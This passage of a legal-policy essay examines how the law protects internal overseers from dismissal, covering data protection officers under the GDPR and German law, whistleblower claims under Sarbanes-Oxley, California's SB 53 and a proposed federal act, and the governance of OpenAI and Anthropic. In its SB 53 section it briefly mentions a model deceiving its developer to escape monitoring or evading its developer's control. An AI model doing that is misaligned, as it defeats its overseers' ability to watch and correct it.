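The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also restricts the board. It requires a data protection officer at all public authorities except courts, and at companies whose core activities involve monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer advises the company on the law, monitors whether it complies, and is the regulator's contact. Her monitoring includes audits, so her job is a narrow version of a head of audit's.

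Under Article 38(3), the company may not instruct her on how to carry out her tasks, and it may not dismiss or penalise her "for performing" them. She reports directly to the highest level of management. The ban on dismissal and penalties binds directors as well as executives, and it applies whether she is an employee or an outside contractor. A regulator can fine a company that breaks Article 38 up to €10 million or 2 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

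The weakness of this protection is that it depends on the reason for the dismissal. A company that wants to punish its data protection officer is unlikely to say so in the dismissal letter. It will cite a reorganisation, a budget cut or a loss of confidence, and someone then has to show that the stated reason is false. Laws against retaliation have the same weakness.

### Germany's requirement of just cause

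German law avoids much of this difficulty by requiring the employer to have a good enough reason, whatever its motive. Under the Federal Data Protection Act, a company that must appoint a data protection officer can remove her from the post only for just cause. It also needs just cause to end her employment, both while she holds the post and for a year afterward. Without that extra year, a company could move her to another job and dismiss her a month later.

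The act borrows its standard from section 626 of the Civil Code, which governs dismissal without notice. The employer must point to facts that, once a court has weighed both sides' interests, make it unreasonable to expect the employer to keep the officer even until an ordinary notice period ends. It must also act within two weeks of learning those facts. The deadline limits a tactic that worried Chief Justice Roberts in Lisa Cook's case, the use of an old misstep as a pretext. A German employer normally cannot wait to act on a known offence until the officer reports something awkward, though it can still look for an offence it does not yet know about.

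A dismissal that violates the act is void. The officer legally remains an employee, so the company cannot end her employment by paying the rest of her salary.

### The reorganisation at Leistritz

A German company, Leistritz, hired a woman the courts call LH as head of legal affairs on 15 January 2018 and made her data protection officer two weeks later. On 13 July it gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource its legal and data protection work. German law generally requires an employer to justify a dismissal only after six months of employment. LH was just short of that, so she had little basis for challenging her dismissal apart from the special rule for data protection officers.

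Two lower courts held that the restructuring was not just cause. On appeal, the Federal Labour Court (the Bundesarbeitsgericht) doubted whether Germany could go further than the GDPR, which forbids dismissal only if it is for performing the officer's tasks. Nobody had established that Leistritz dismissed LH for that reason. Most German scholars thought the stricter rule was ordinary employment law and therefore for Germany to decide. A minority thought it conflicted with EU law and put companies under economic pressure to keep an officer long after appointing one.

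In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the majority of the scholars. The judges reasoned that Article 38(3) is meant to preserve the officer's independence in her work, not to govern her whole employment relationship. Protection from dismissal in general belongs to social policy, where member states may set stricter rules than the EU's. But the judges added that national law may not protect an officer so strongly that a company has to keep one who no longer has the professional qualities for the job or does not do it as the GDPR requires.

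The case then went back to Germany, where the Federal Labour Court ruled for LH two months later. Niemann and Wypych, in *BAG follows ECJ ruling*, report that the judges found the company's account of its restructuring too general. The judges did not rule out that reorganisation could be just cause if the job had really disappeared and the employer would otherwise have to pay the former officer for years. According to the headnotes of the Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 225/20* (2022), the rule limits the employer's constitutional freedom to run its business, but proportionately. An employer that gave only ordinary notice also cannot defend the dismissal later by showing that just cause existed.

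How the law treats reorganisations matters for any overseer who can be dismissed only for cause. If abolishing her post always counted as cause, a chief executive could get rid of her by hiring an outside firm to do the same work, but if it never counted, a company could not close a department it no longer needed. The German court let a narrow set of genuine reorganisations count as cause and made the employer prove that its case qualifies, which seems about right.

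### A conflict of interest at X-FAB

The next case was about what happens when there is a good reason to remove the officer. A man known as FC chaired the works council at X-FAB Dresden, a chip manufacturer. A works council is an elected body that represents employees and takes part in many decisions about them. In June 2015, X-FAB Dresden and other companies in the group each appointed him data protection officer.

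In September 2017 the data protection commissioner of the state of Thuringia questioned whether FC could do both jobs. X-FAB's parent company defended him, citing a 2011 ruling of the Federal Labour Court. On 24 November the commissioner rejected that argument, concluded that the company had no valid officer, and warned of a fine of up to €50,000. A week later the companies removed FC. He sued to keep the post and won in the first two courts.

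In *X-FAB Dresden GmbH & Co. KG v FC* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a member state may require just cause both for removing a data protection officer from the post and for ending the officer's employment. But its law may not keep an officer in place if a conflict of interest stops him from working independently. Such a conflict can arise when his other duties involve deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data, since reviewing those decisions is his job. National courts must judge this case by case.

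The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *9 AZR 383/19* (2023) then upheld FC's removal. A works council decides what information about employees it needs and how to handle it. Its chair votes on those decisions and represents the council to others, so FC would have had to review choices he had helped to make. The court left open whether an ordinary member has the same problem. *9 AZR 621/19* (2023), which the court decided the same day, confirmed that the just-cause rule for removal from the post is compatible with EU law.

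The court treated an overlap as a conflict only if it was serious enough to put the officer's independence in doubt. An officer who is also an employee inevitably monitors her own workplace and sometimes has to assess the results of her own advice. By the same reasoning, a head of audit at an AI company could probably advise engineers on documenting a safety test, but should not sit on the committee that approves a model's release.

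The court also rejected X-FAB's argument that FC's appointment had been invalid from the start. Otherwise an employer could avoid the just-cause rule by finding a flaw in its own appointment. A company may still be able to avoid the rule by giving its overseer conflicting duties and then removing her for having them. The GDPR makes the company responsible for preventing such conflicts, so a court might refuse to let it rely on one it had created, but X-FAB's case did not raise that question.

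### How the German protection can lapse

Germany's just-cause rule applies only where the law requires a data protection officer. At present, a company needs one if at least 20 people regularly work with automated processing of personal data. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *2 AZR 223/19* (2019) held, under an earlier version of the law, that the special protection ends when staff numbers fall below the threshold, though the one-year protection then begins.

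The government now wants to abolish the German threshold. The Chancellor and the heads of the German states agreed on this in December 2025, over the objections of the officers' professional association, BvD. BvD (2025) argued that companies would keep all their duties under privacy law and merely shift the work to their managers and outside lawyers. The association has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that the duties would remain.

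A draft from the Interior Ministry, dated 27 November 2026, would put the decision into effect on 1 January 2028. *Bürokratieabbau per Hintertür* (de lege data, 2026) explains that the change is part of a bill on administrative procedure and that the ministry's announcement of the bill does not mention it. Only officers whose appointment EU law requires would keep the special protection from dismissal, and the draft contains no transitional rule for the others. An officer in LH's position would lose the protection that saved her job unless her company also met the GDPR's own test for having to appoint an officer. A large AI company that monitors millions of users would probably meet that test. Even if the draft does not become law, it shows that a statute protects an overseer only as long as the legislature chooses to keep it.

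### Dismissal only with a regulator's consent

The EU gives stronger protection to the data protection officers of its own institutions, such as the European Commission and the European Parliament. Article 44 of Regulation 2018/1725 repeats the GDPR's ban on dismissing an officer for performing her tasks. It also allows an institution to dismiss her only if she no longer meets the conditions required for her duties and the European Data Protection Supervisor consents. The Supervisor is an independent authority that enforces privacy law against the institutions. A 2001 regulation already required its consent.

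Article 44 avoids most of the weaknesses in the other rules. The institution cannot dismiss the officer by citing a reorganisation or an unexplained "loss of confidence". It must also persuade the Supervisor before the dismissal takes effect, so the officer keeps her files and access during the dispute. A German officer, by contrast, may have to spend years in court to establish that she was still employed.

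The EU also protects the Supervisor's own independence. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, jointly appoint him for five years. Only the Court of Justice can dismiss him, and only for serious misconduct or because he no longer meets the conditions for the post.

Under the EU's rule, the officer serves for three to five years and can be reappointed, but the institution does not need the Supervisor's consent to let her term expire. An officer who wants another term therefore still has a reason to please the institution she monitors.

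EU institutions are public bodies, but some private employers also need outside consent to dismiss certain employees. In France, occupational doctors examine workers and report on workplace dangers. A company or health service that employs one needs a labour inspector's authorisation to dismiss her. She is in a similar position to a safety auditor, because her findings can cost her employer money and the workers have no other doctor inside the company. A legislature could apply the same model to the head of audit at an AI company.

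### An overseer who is incompetent or excluded

All these protections can also keep bad overseers in their jobs, a risk European judges have taken seriously. Besides the limit in *Leistritz*, the Federal Labour Court listed other grounds for removal in FC's case, including betraying secrets, persistently neglecting the duty to monitor, and losing the expertise or reliability the job requires. A state regulator can also demand an officer's removal, which helps when the company is happy with an officer who finds nothing.

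This deals with the worst cases but not with mediocre ones. An auditor who writes slow, vague reports has probably not given her employer just cause for dismissal, even though a good company would want to replace her. The law is also not fully settled. Niemann and Wypych note that the Federal Labour Court seems to think removing a poor officer from the post will usually be enough, so the company may have to keep employing her in another role. That is easier for a company than keeping an incompetent overseer, and it seems a reasonable burden to accept for the protection. But the burden would be much heavier for a small company than for a large one.

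Exclusion may be the more serious problem. A chief executive who cannot dismiss the head of audit can still stop inviting her to meetings, move sensitive discussions to private messages, and tell staff to answer only the questions she asks. Protecting her from dismissal might even encourage this. Managers may speak freely to an auditor they can dismiss because they expect her to be careful with what she learns, and they may become more guarded once they lose that control. But their frankness was worth less than it seems if she could not safely report what she heard.

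The GDPR guards against exclusion by requiring a company to involve its data protection officer "properly and in a timely manner" in every issue that concerns personal data, and to give her the resources and access she needs. But she can complain only about exclusions she discovers, so a right to read the records directly helps more than a right to be told things. In the running example, the head of audit learned about the disabled control from logs and emails. If she can open those without asking anyone, the chief executive has to falsify or delete records to keep her uninformed, which is riskier than not inviting her to a meeting.

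### Whether protection changes behaviour

There is little direct evidence that these laws make overseers more willing to report problems, because nobody records when an officer softens a finding or an employer decides not to attempt a dismissal. In the Independent Directors Council's *Board Oversight of Fund Compliance*, written after several years of experience with Rule 38a-1, fund directors describe the chief compliance officer as one of the rule's most important additions. Their view is useful because they work with the officer, but it concerns the whole role and doesn't show how much the limit on removal contributes.

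The effect on employers is easier to see. The lawyers Niemann and Wypych advise companies that want flexibility to appoint a data protection officer for a limited term or to hire one from outside. Their advice suggests that the German rule constrains employers, and that strong protection for employees pushes some of the work towards people who lack it. An outside officer has no employment for the law to preserve, and an officer appointed for two years has to consider whether the company will renew the appointment.

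Germany could soon provide a better test. If the Interior Ministry's draft becomes law, some data protection officers will lose their special protection in 2028 while others keep it. Researchers could then compare how often each group reports breaches or objects to new projects. The comparison would be imperfect because many companies that the GDPR does not require to have an officer would probably abolish the post, and those that kept one voluntarily would tend to be the ones that valued the officer's work.

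### Private employees and the President's removal power

An American legislature could copy any of these rules for private companies without conflicting with *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerns officers who exercise the President's executive power. A company's head of audit exercises the company's authority, and Article II of the Constitution gives no power to the chief executive or board that might want to dismiss her.

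Congress has long restricted private dismissals. In *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel* (1937), the Supreme Court upheld a law that forbids companies to dismiss workers for union activity, along with an order that a steel company reinstate ten men. The law still binds private employers, although President Trump has dismissed a member of the labour board that enforces it.

The constitutional problem would return if Congress gave the overseer government power. A duty to report safety breaches to a federal agency probably would not be enough to cause it. Banks must report suspicious transactions to the government, and that does not make their compliance staff federal officers. But if a statute let the head of audit fine her company, or issue orders with the force of federal law to withdraw a model, a court might treat her as an officer of the United States. A government evaluator stationed inside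 the company might well be one too. Her for-cause protection would then be open to the same challenge as an FTC commissioner's. Alternatively, the court might object that Congress had given government power to a private person without enough supervision.

Congress could not avoid this by declaring the head of audit a private employee. It set up the accounting oversight board as a nonprofit corporation and wrote into the statute that its members were not federal officers. In 2010 both sides in the lawsuit over the board agreed that the members were federal officers for constitutional purposes, and the Supreme Court struck down their protection from dismissal. It would be safer if any power the head of audit has to halt a release came from the company, and the statute restricted only her dismissal.

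Congress could probably require an AI company to get a federal agency's approval before dismissing its head of audit, because that would limit the company and not the President. But the President could usually remove the agency's head, so a company in favour with the White House might get approval within a day, while one out of favour might have to keep an incompetent auditor. A state could give the consent right to its own regulator, whom the President cannot remove, but in many states the governor can remove that regulator.

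## Retaliation claims and getting the job back

Most American companies can dismiss a head of audit without an outsider's consent. If a company dismisses her for reporting wrongdoing, her main legal protection is the right to sue afterwards. The best-known law giving this right is section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal. California and the European Union now have laws that apply directly to AI companies, and a similar bill is before Congress.

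### A claim under section 806

Section 806 covers employees of publicly traded companies and, since a 2014 Supreme Court decision, employees of their private contractors. It generally does not cover employees of a privately held AI company.

The employee must have reported conduct that she reasonably believed to be mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of federal law on defrauding shareholders. She can be mistaken, as long as someone with her training and experience could have believed the same thing. Courts therefore expect more of a company's chief lawyer than of a junior auditor, and would probably expect more of a head of audit too.

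She must also have reported to a federal agency, a member of Congress, a supervisor, or anyone at the company with authority to investigate, which includes the audit committee. The law doesn't protect reports to newspapers, and in 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two auditors whom Boeing had fired for talking to a Seattle paper.

Section 806's list of protected subjects does not include model safety, and courts read the list strictly. Sanford Wadler, the chief lawyer at Bio-Rad Laboratories, lost his job after telling its audit committee about possible bribery, and a jury awarded him about $11 million in 2017. As Proskauer explains, the appeals court vacated the section 806 part of the verdict because the judge had wrongly told jurors that the list covered parts of a foreign-bribery statute. Wadler kept about $8 million, which he had won under California law, according to Willkie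 (2019).

A claim goes through these stages:

1. The employee complains to the Labor Department within 180 days of the retaliation or of learning about it.
2. If investigators find reasonable cause to believe that the company retaliated, the department can order it to reinstate her at once. The company can demand a hearing, but its objection does not suspend the order.
3. An administrative law judge hears the case afresh. Either side can appeal to the department's review board and then to a federal appeals court.
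4. If the department takes more than 180 days to reach a final decision, and she did not cause the delay in bad faith, she can start again in a federal district court and ask for a jury.
5. If she wins, she is entitled to reinstatement with her old seniority, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal costs.

Preliminary reinstatement, in the second stage, could return an overseer to her files while the dispute continues, but companies have sometimes refused to obey these orders, and courts have not always enforced them. In 2006 a divided federal appeals court threw out an injunction that had enforced one. David Welch, the finance chief of Cardinal Bankshares, a small Virginia bank, had the same trouble at a later stage. An administrative law judge ruled for him in 2004 and later ordered the bank to take him back. The bank refused, a federal judge declined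 to enforce the order, and in 2007 the review board reversed the administrative law judge's decision.

### Murray v. UBS and the reason for a dismissal

Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities at the bank UBS. He told his supervisor that the trading desk was pressing him to slant it, and UBS dismissed him in February 2012. A jury found for him. Miller Nash puts the damages at $903,300, including $653,300 in back pay, plus $1.77 million for legal fees and costs.

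Section 806 divides the burden of proof using a rule Congress borrowed from an airline safety statute. The employee must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the dismissal, meaning it played some part even if other reasons mattered more. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway.

An appeals court overturned Murray's verdict in 2022 because the jury had not considered whether UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling on 8 February 2024 (SCOTUSblog, *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*). An employee must show that the employer treated her worse because of her report, but need not show that it bore her any ill will (Morrison Foerster, *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff*, 2024). A kind motive is therefore no defence. The justices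 gave the example of an employer who moves a whistleblower because he might be happier in a job without reporting duties to the SEC.

Directors who dismiss a head of audit may sincerely think that she has become a distraction, or that the company needs calm before a product launch. Their sincerity doesn't protect them if her report is what made her a distraction.

In February 2025 the appeals court again overturned the verdict in Murray's favor because of an instruction to the jury. According to Employment Law Worldview, the trial judge had told jurors that a report counts as a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision. The appeals court reasoned that something can tend to affect decisions without having affected this one, and it ordered a new trial thirteen years after Murray's dismissal.

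### The internal auditor at BofI

Charles Erhart joined BofI Federal Bank as an internal auditor in September 2013. *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, describes what the jury heard about the next two years. Someone at the bank asked him to remove a negative finding from an audit report because it might come out in a lawsuit. After he put his concerns in writing, his appraisal got worse, and managers suggested that he rely less on email. The senior vice-president for audit and compliance remarked in passing that if Erhart kept turning over rocks, he would find a snake and get bitten.

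Erhart's supervisor, Jonathan Ball, planned to take the problems to the audit committee but walked out of his job on 5 March 2015, during an examination by the OCC, the bank's main regulator. Erhart contacted the OCC the next morning and did not go to work. That day the bank opened the locked cabinets at his desk, found a memo about suspected wrongdoing by the chief executive, and tried to dismiss Erhart immediately, although its attendance policy allowed three days of unexplained absence.

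Erhart asked for medical leave before the letter reached him. BofI normally contacted employees shortly before their leave ended, but it did not contact him. On 9 June it dismissed him for failing to come back.

The bank said Erhart had abandoned his job, strayed outside the scope of his audits and got his facts wrong. It sued him, and separately sued his mother and his girlfriend. In 2022, after a three-week trial, the jury rejected all six of the bank's claims against him. It awarded him $1 million for retaliation, and $500,000 for defamation over a call with investors in which the chief executive had called him incompetent. He could not claim lost pay because his side had not produced an estimate of it before the trial. The judge later added $2.4 million for his lawyers, according to Proskauer's *CA District Court Upholds $1.5 Million Jury Verdict* (2023).

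Three Ninth Circuit judges rejected BofI's appeal on 6 February 2025 in *Erhart v. BofI Federal Bank* (2025). The bank argued that it would have dismissed anyone who failed to return from leave. It had a written policy to that effect but no evidence that it had ever dismissed another employee under it, so the jury was free to disbelieve the bank.

Erhart is the closest to a head of audit among these claimants. His case is encouraging because he proved retaliation without an email admitting the motive, relying instead on timing, a passing remark, and a series of departures from the bank's normal practice. But winning took him almost ten years, and the award did not return him to the bank. By the trial he had taken a low-level compliance post and then part-time work he got through former colleagues.

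### How often claimants win

Most employees who claim retaliation do much worse than Erhart did. Richard Moberly, a law professor, studied the first three years of section 806 in *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007). Employees won 3.6 per cent of the cases that investigators decided and 6.5 per cent of those that went on to administrative law judges. Many lost on legal points, before anyone considered why the company had dismissed them.

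These figures are old, and they leave out settlements, which is presumably how many of the stronger cases end. Congress also improved the law in 2010 by extending the deadline from 90 to 180 days and clarifying that the section covers subsidiaries. Even so, an employee deciding whether to report her chief executive could not reasonably count on winning.

There is less evidence on how many people get their jobs back, and the most useful comparison is with workers dismissed for union activity. Paul Weiler's *Promises to Keep* (1983) reviews studies showing that only about 40 per cent of those with a right to reinstatement took it up, and most of those who went back left within a year or two. Returning sounds even harder for a head of audit, who would be working on the files of the executives she had accused.

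### Why courts seldom order reinstatement

Section 806 lists reinstatement first among its remedies, but judges often award "front pay" instead, which is money for lost future earnings. In *Pollard v. E. I. du Pont de Nemours* (2001), a sex discrimination case, the Supreme Court described front pay as a substitute when continuing hostility makes a return unworkable. Judges also worry about displacing an innocent successor and having to supervise a working relationship between parties who distrust each other. After five or ten years of delay, the old job may no longer exist, or the claimant may not want it.

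Retaliation usually produces hostility, so if hostility always ruled out reinstatement, the most hostile employers would be the least likely to have to take an employee back. Hostility is also a weaker reason to refuse reinstatement to a head of audit than to a finance chief, who can't do much without the chief executive's confidence. A head of audit is supposed to be able to work without it, and if she reports to an audit committee that still trusts her, a judge has less reason to treat the chief executive's anger as decisive.

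She would still face the problem that the inspectors general faced in *Storch v. Hegseth*. The judge declined to reinstate them because the President could lawfully remove them again on 30 days' notice, and an employee at will isn't guaranteed even 30 days in the job. Her best answer is that a second dismissal for the same report would also be illegal, and the company would have to convince a court that it had found a different reason.

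### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) was the first of these laws written for AI companies. It applies to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts extra duties on "large" ones, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million.

California's SB 53 gives special protection to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* reads the definition as ambiguous but probably wide enough to cover most staff whose work relates to AI safety.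 A head of audit who tests safety controls should qualify on that reading. A company might reply that she assesses its controls and not the risk itself, so it would be sensible for her job description to include responsibility for that risk.

A covered employee may report a breach of the act. They may also report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. But a risk is catastrophic only if the model would contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, and only by certain routes, such as helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. An auditor who finds a disabled control may have no idea how many people it could hurt.

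She can take either kind of report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate the problem. The head of audit would often be such an employee herself, so the law also protects engineers who bring her evidence. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports every quarter with their officers and directors, except anyone accused in them.

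The burden of proof is the same as under section 806, but the remedies are different. An employee can ask for a temporary injunction by showing reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. The judge must consider whether her treatment will frighten other employees, and the injunction stays in force during an appeal. This could keep her in the job while the case continues, as a court order kept Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve. The injunction does not stop the company from dismissing her for unrelated conduct.

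The fines are a much weaker deterrent than the auditor's own lawsuit. LawAI points out that the state can fine an employer only $10,000 for retaliating, but up to $1 million for some other breaches of the act. If fines were the only penalty, a company that expected an auditor's report to expose one of those breaches would pay less by silencing her.

The act also leaves out contractors, so if an AI company hires an outside firm to run its internal audit, the people doing the work may have no protection.

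### The bill in Congress

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which U.S. Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties, would fill several of these gaps. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors at companies of any size, publicly traded or not. It would protect them when they report a breach of federal law connected with AI, a security lapse that might let someone steal an advanced system, or a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if that danger is not catastrophic.

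A claimant would begin at the Labor Department and could move to a federal court after 180 days, as under section 806. If she won, her remedies would include reinstatement and twice her lost pay. A head of audit who earned $500,000 a year and spent three years out of work would receive $3 million in back pay, before interest. Her employer could not make her waive these rights or take the dispute to private arbitration.

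The bill has not become law. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, updated in June 2026, showed no action since a Senate committee received the bill the day it was introduced. Also in June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, thought the amendment gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, describe the Senate version approved in committee.

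### The EU directive

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects more people than the American laws do, including contractors, shareholders, directors and, as LawAI notes, family members, who may well work in the same industry. The whistleblower needs reasonable grounds to believe her information is true. She can go to a regulator without first raising the matter inside the company, and in limited circumstances, such as imminent danger to the public, she can go to the press.

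Once she shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the directive presumes that the harm was retaliation. The employer has to prove that it acted on "duly justified grounds". That is easier for her than the American test, under which she must first connect the report to the dismissal.

Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Disabling a safety control could well breach those duties. But the EU whistleblower directive works through the laws of 27 member states, which decide whether a dismissed employee gets her job back. It may be little help to a head of audit who works in San Francisco under a California contract, even if her company sells its models in Europe.

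### When reporting is the job

Employers have sometimes argued that whistleblowers are protected only when they step outside their normal duties, so an auditor who reports a problem isn't protected because reporting problems is her job. If courts accepted this argument, the law would exclude the people most likely to find problems.

The argument that section 806 doesn't protect reports made as part of an employee's job has mostly failed. The Labor Department's review board rejected it in 2010 in an internal auditor's case against Morgan Stanley, and both Erhart and Wadler were doing their jobs when they reported. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects a disclosure "regardless of whether disclosing the information is part of the employee's job duties". SB 53 has no such wording, but it defines covered employees by their responsibility for risk,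 so excluding reports made as part of the job would leave it very little to protect.

A head of audit's job may still make it harder for her to prove why the company dismissed her. She reports problems every month, so her dismissal will always follow some report, and the company can say that it tolerated dozens of others. An engineer who blows the whistle once can more easily show that the company treated him differently afterward.

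### Whether a broken safety promise counts

In the running example, the chief executive switched off a control that the company had promised to use. Whether the law protects the head of audit for reporting this depends largely on where the company made the promise.

| Where the company made the promise | Section 806, if its shares trade publicly | California law | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
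| In a safety framework that SB 53 requires it to publish | Only if the breach also misled investors or broke an SEC rule | Yes, for any employee | Only if the breach also broke federal law or left a substantial and specific danger |
| In statements to investors | Probably | Probably, as a suspected breach of securities law | Probably |
| In the White House accord or an internal policy | Not by itself | Not by itself, though a covered employee may report a catastrophic risk | Only if it left a substantial and specific danger |

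SB 53 makes the biggest difference because it requires large frontier developers to comply with their own published frameworks. Violating the framework therefore violates state law, and any employee in California can report the violation under section 1102.5. But the duty applies to few companies. In January 2026, LawAI counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer.

A breach of internal policy can also be evidence that a law was broken. Erhart found large loans to criminals and to foreign politicians, and BofI's written policy prohibited lending to people with such political connections. The jury accepted that he could reasonably believe these loans violated a rule on internal controls or the law against defrauding shareholders. An auditor who finds a broken promise should therefore name in her report the law she thinks was broken, as well as the policy.

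### Dismissal for another reason, or for none

Retaliation laws prohibit one reason for dismissing an at-will employee. The employer remains free to dismiss the employee for any other reason, or for none. A company may still dismiss its head of audit because her reports are late, because it is cutting costs, or because a new chief executive prefers someone else.

Dismissing an overseer without giving a reason is risky once she has reported something. The company would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway, and it can hardly prove that without a reason. For a while, then, a retaliation law works rather like a for-cause rule. A careful employer will respond by collecting reasons in advance, through critical appraisals and a plan to reorganise the department.

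Erhart could answer this kind of evidence by comparing his treatment with that of other employees on medical leave. A company has only one head of audit, so neither side in a head of audit's case will have such a comparison. Its absence probably hurts the company more, since the company has the heavier burden of proof, but it also makes the result harder to predict.

Sayidali and colleagues describe a dispute at OpenAI that shows how hard these cases are to judge from outside. The company dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her objections were unrelated to the dismissal and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. The timing and the accusation are both public, but they do not establish why OpenAI dismissed her.

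These laws give the least protection before the overseer has reported anything. A chief executive who learns that the head of audit has opened his emails might dismiss her while her findings are still in draft, and she would then have to argue that the investigation itself was protected. When the bank found Erhart's memo about his chief executive in a locked cabinet, he had already told his supervisor about many of his concerns. A head of audit who finds something serious should send the audit committee a short written notice the same day and finish the full report later.

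## Whether an AI company's head of audit can be protected

A notice to the audit committee helps a head of audit only if her company has such a committee and has assigned her to examine its models. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the White House accord, but it is unclear whether either has an internal audit function that covers model safety, who its head would report to, or who could dismiss her. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, says in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) that outsiders struggle to judge how well these companies are governed because "they're not required to make very much public".

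Anthropic (2026) announced the closing of its initial public offering on 20 November, and its shares now trade on Nasdaq, so it has to disclose more than it used to. The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq proposed the same rule in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which excuses it from having a majority of independent directors. It still needs an audit committee, whose members must all be independent within a year of the listing.

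Federal law also requires the managers of a listed company to assess its controls over financial reporting, and many companies use internal auditors for that work. A control that stops a model from helping to build a weapon is not a financial control, so a company could meet all of these rules with an audit department that never examines its models.

Delaware's default rules apply to OpenAI and Anthropic unless they have adopted special ones. Under those defaults, the board can dismiss a head of audit who is an officer, and the chief executive can probably dismiss one who isn't. But both companies have a body above the board that could protect the head of audit.

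### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must balance stockholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26 per cent of the shares but can appoint and remove every director. According to a critical commentary in Fortune (2026), this control comes from a special share of Class N stock, which also gives the foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions".

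The attorneys general of California and Delaware had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because it began as a charity. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), they obtained 20 concessions in a memorandum with California and a statement from Delaware. The group considers the most important to be that directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. The group had opposed OpenAI's original plan, and in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) it called the outcome a substantial improvement, though still contrary to the charity's purpose.

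The California memorandum also gives powers to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI formed in May 2024. The committee can require changes to safety procedures, and it can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, as Stokel-Walker explains, an internal advisory group assesses each model's risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee decides whether the model is safe to release. The committee can overrule that decision only if it learns about a problem in time, and a head of audit who reported to it directly would be a good source of that information.

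OpenAI's articles don't define what counts as a safety and security decision, so it is unclear whether dismissing the head of audit would be one. If it would, directors could not justify her dismissal by the cost of a delayed release, and the foundation could claim the final say. Otherwise, her dismissal is an ordinary personnel matter. OpenAI could settle this in a sentence, and a candidate for the job would be wise to ask it to do so before accepting.

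The foundation would also protect a head of audit better if different people ran it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that nearly every foundation director also sits on the company's board. Two exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano. Kolter chairs the safety committee and serves only on the foundation's board. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026, and he attends the company's board as a non-voting observer. A head of audit could take a complaint about the company's directors to these two, but they could not outvote those directors on the foundation's board.

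### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, also a public benefit corporation, splits control between a trust and its founders. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and can remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders own a company whose single Class F share carries 50.1 per cent of the general stockholder vote, enough to elect the other three directors (Zinner 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). The trust also holds a single share, of Class T stock, which has no claim on profits.

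The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the trust as a "purpose trust" under Delaware law, meaning that trustees manage it for a purpose rather than for the benefit of particular people. It has five trustee positions, one of which was vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus. The trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They are supposed to have no financial stake in Anthropic, though its founders helped choose the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people this way is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

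The trustees include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the heads of a health charity and a national security think tank, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. That may be acceptable for a head of audit, because trustees deciding whether a dismissal is retaliation need sound judgement and some distance from the company more than an understanding of how to train a model.

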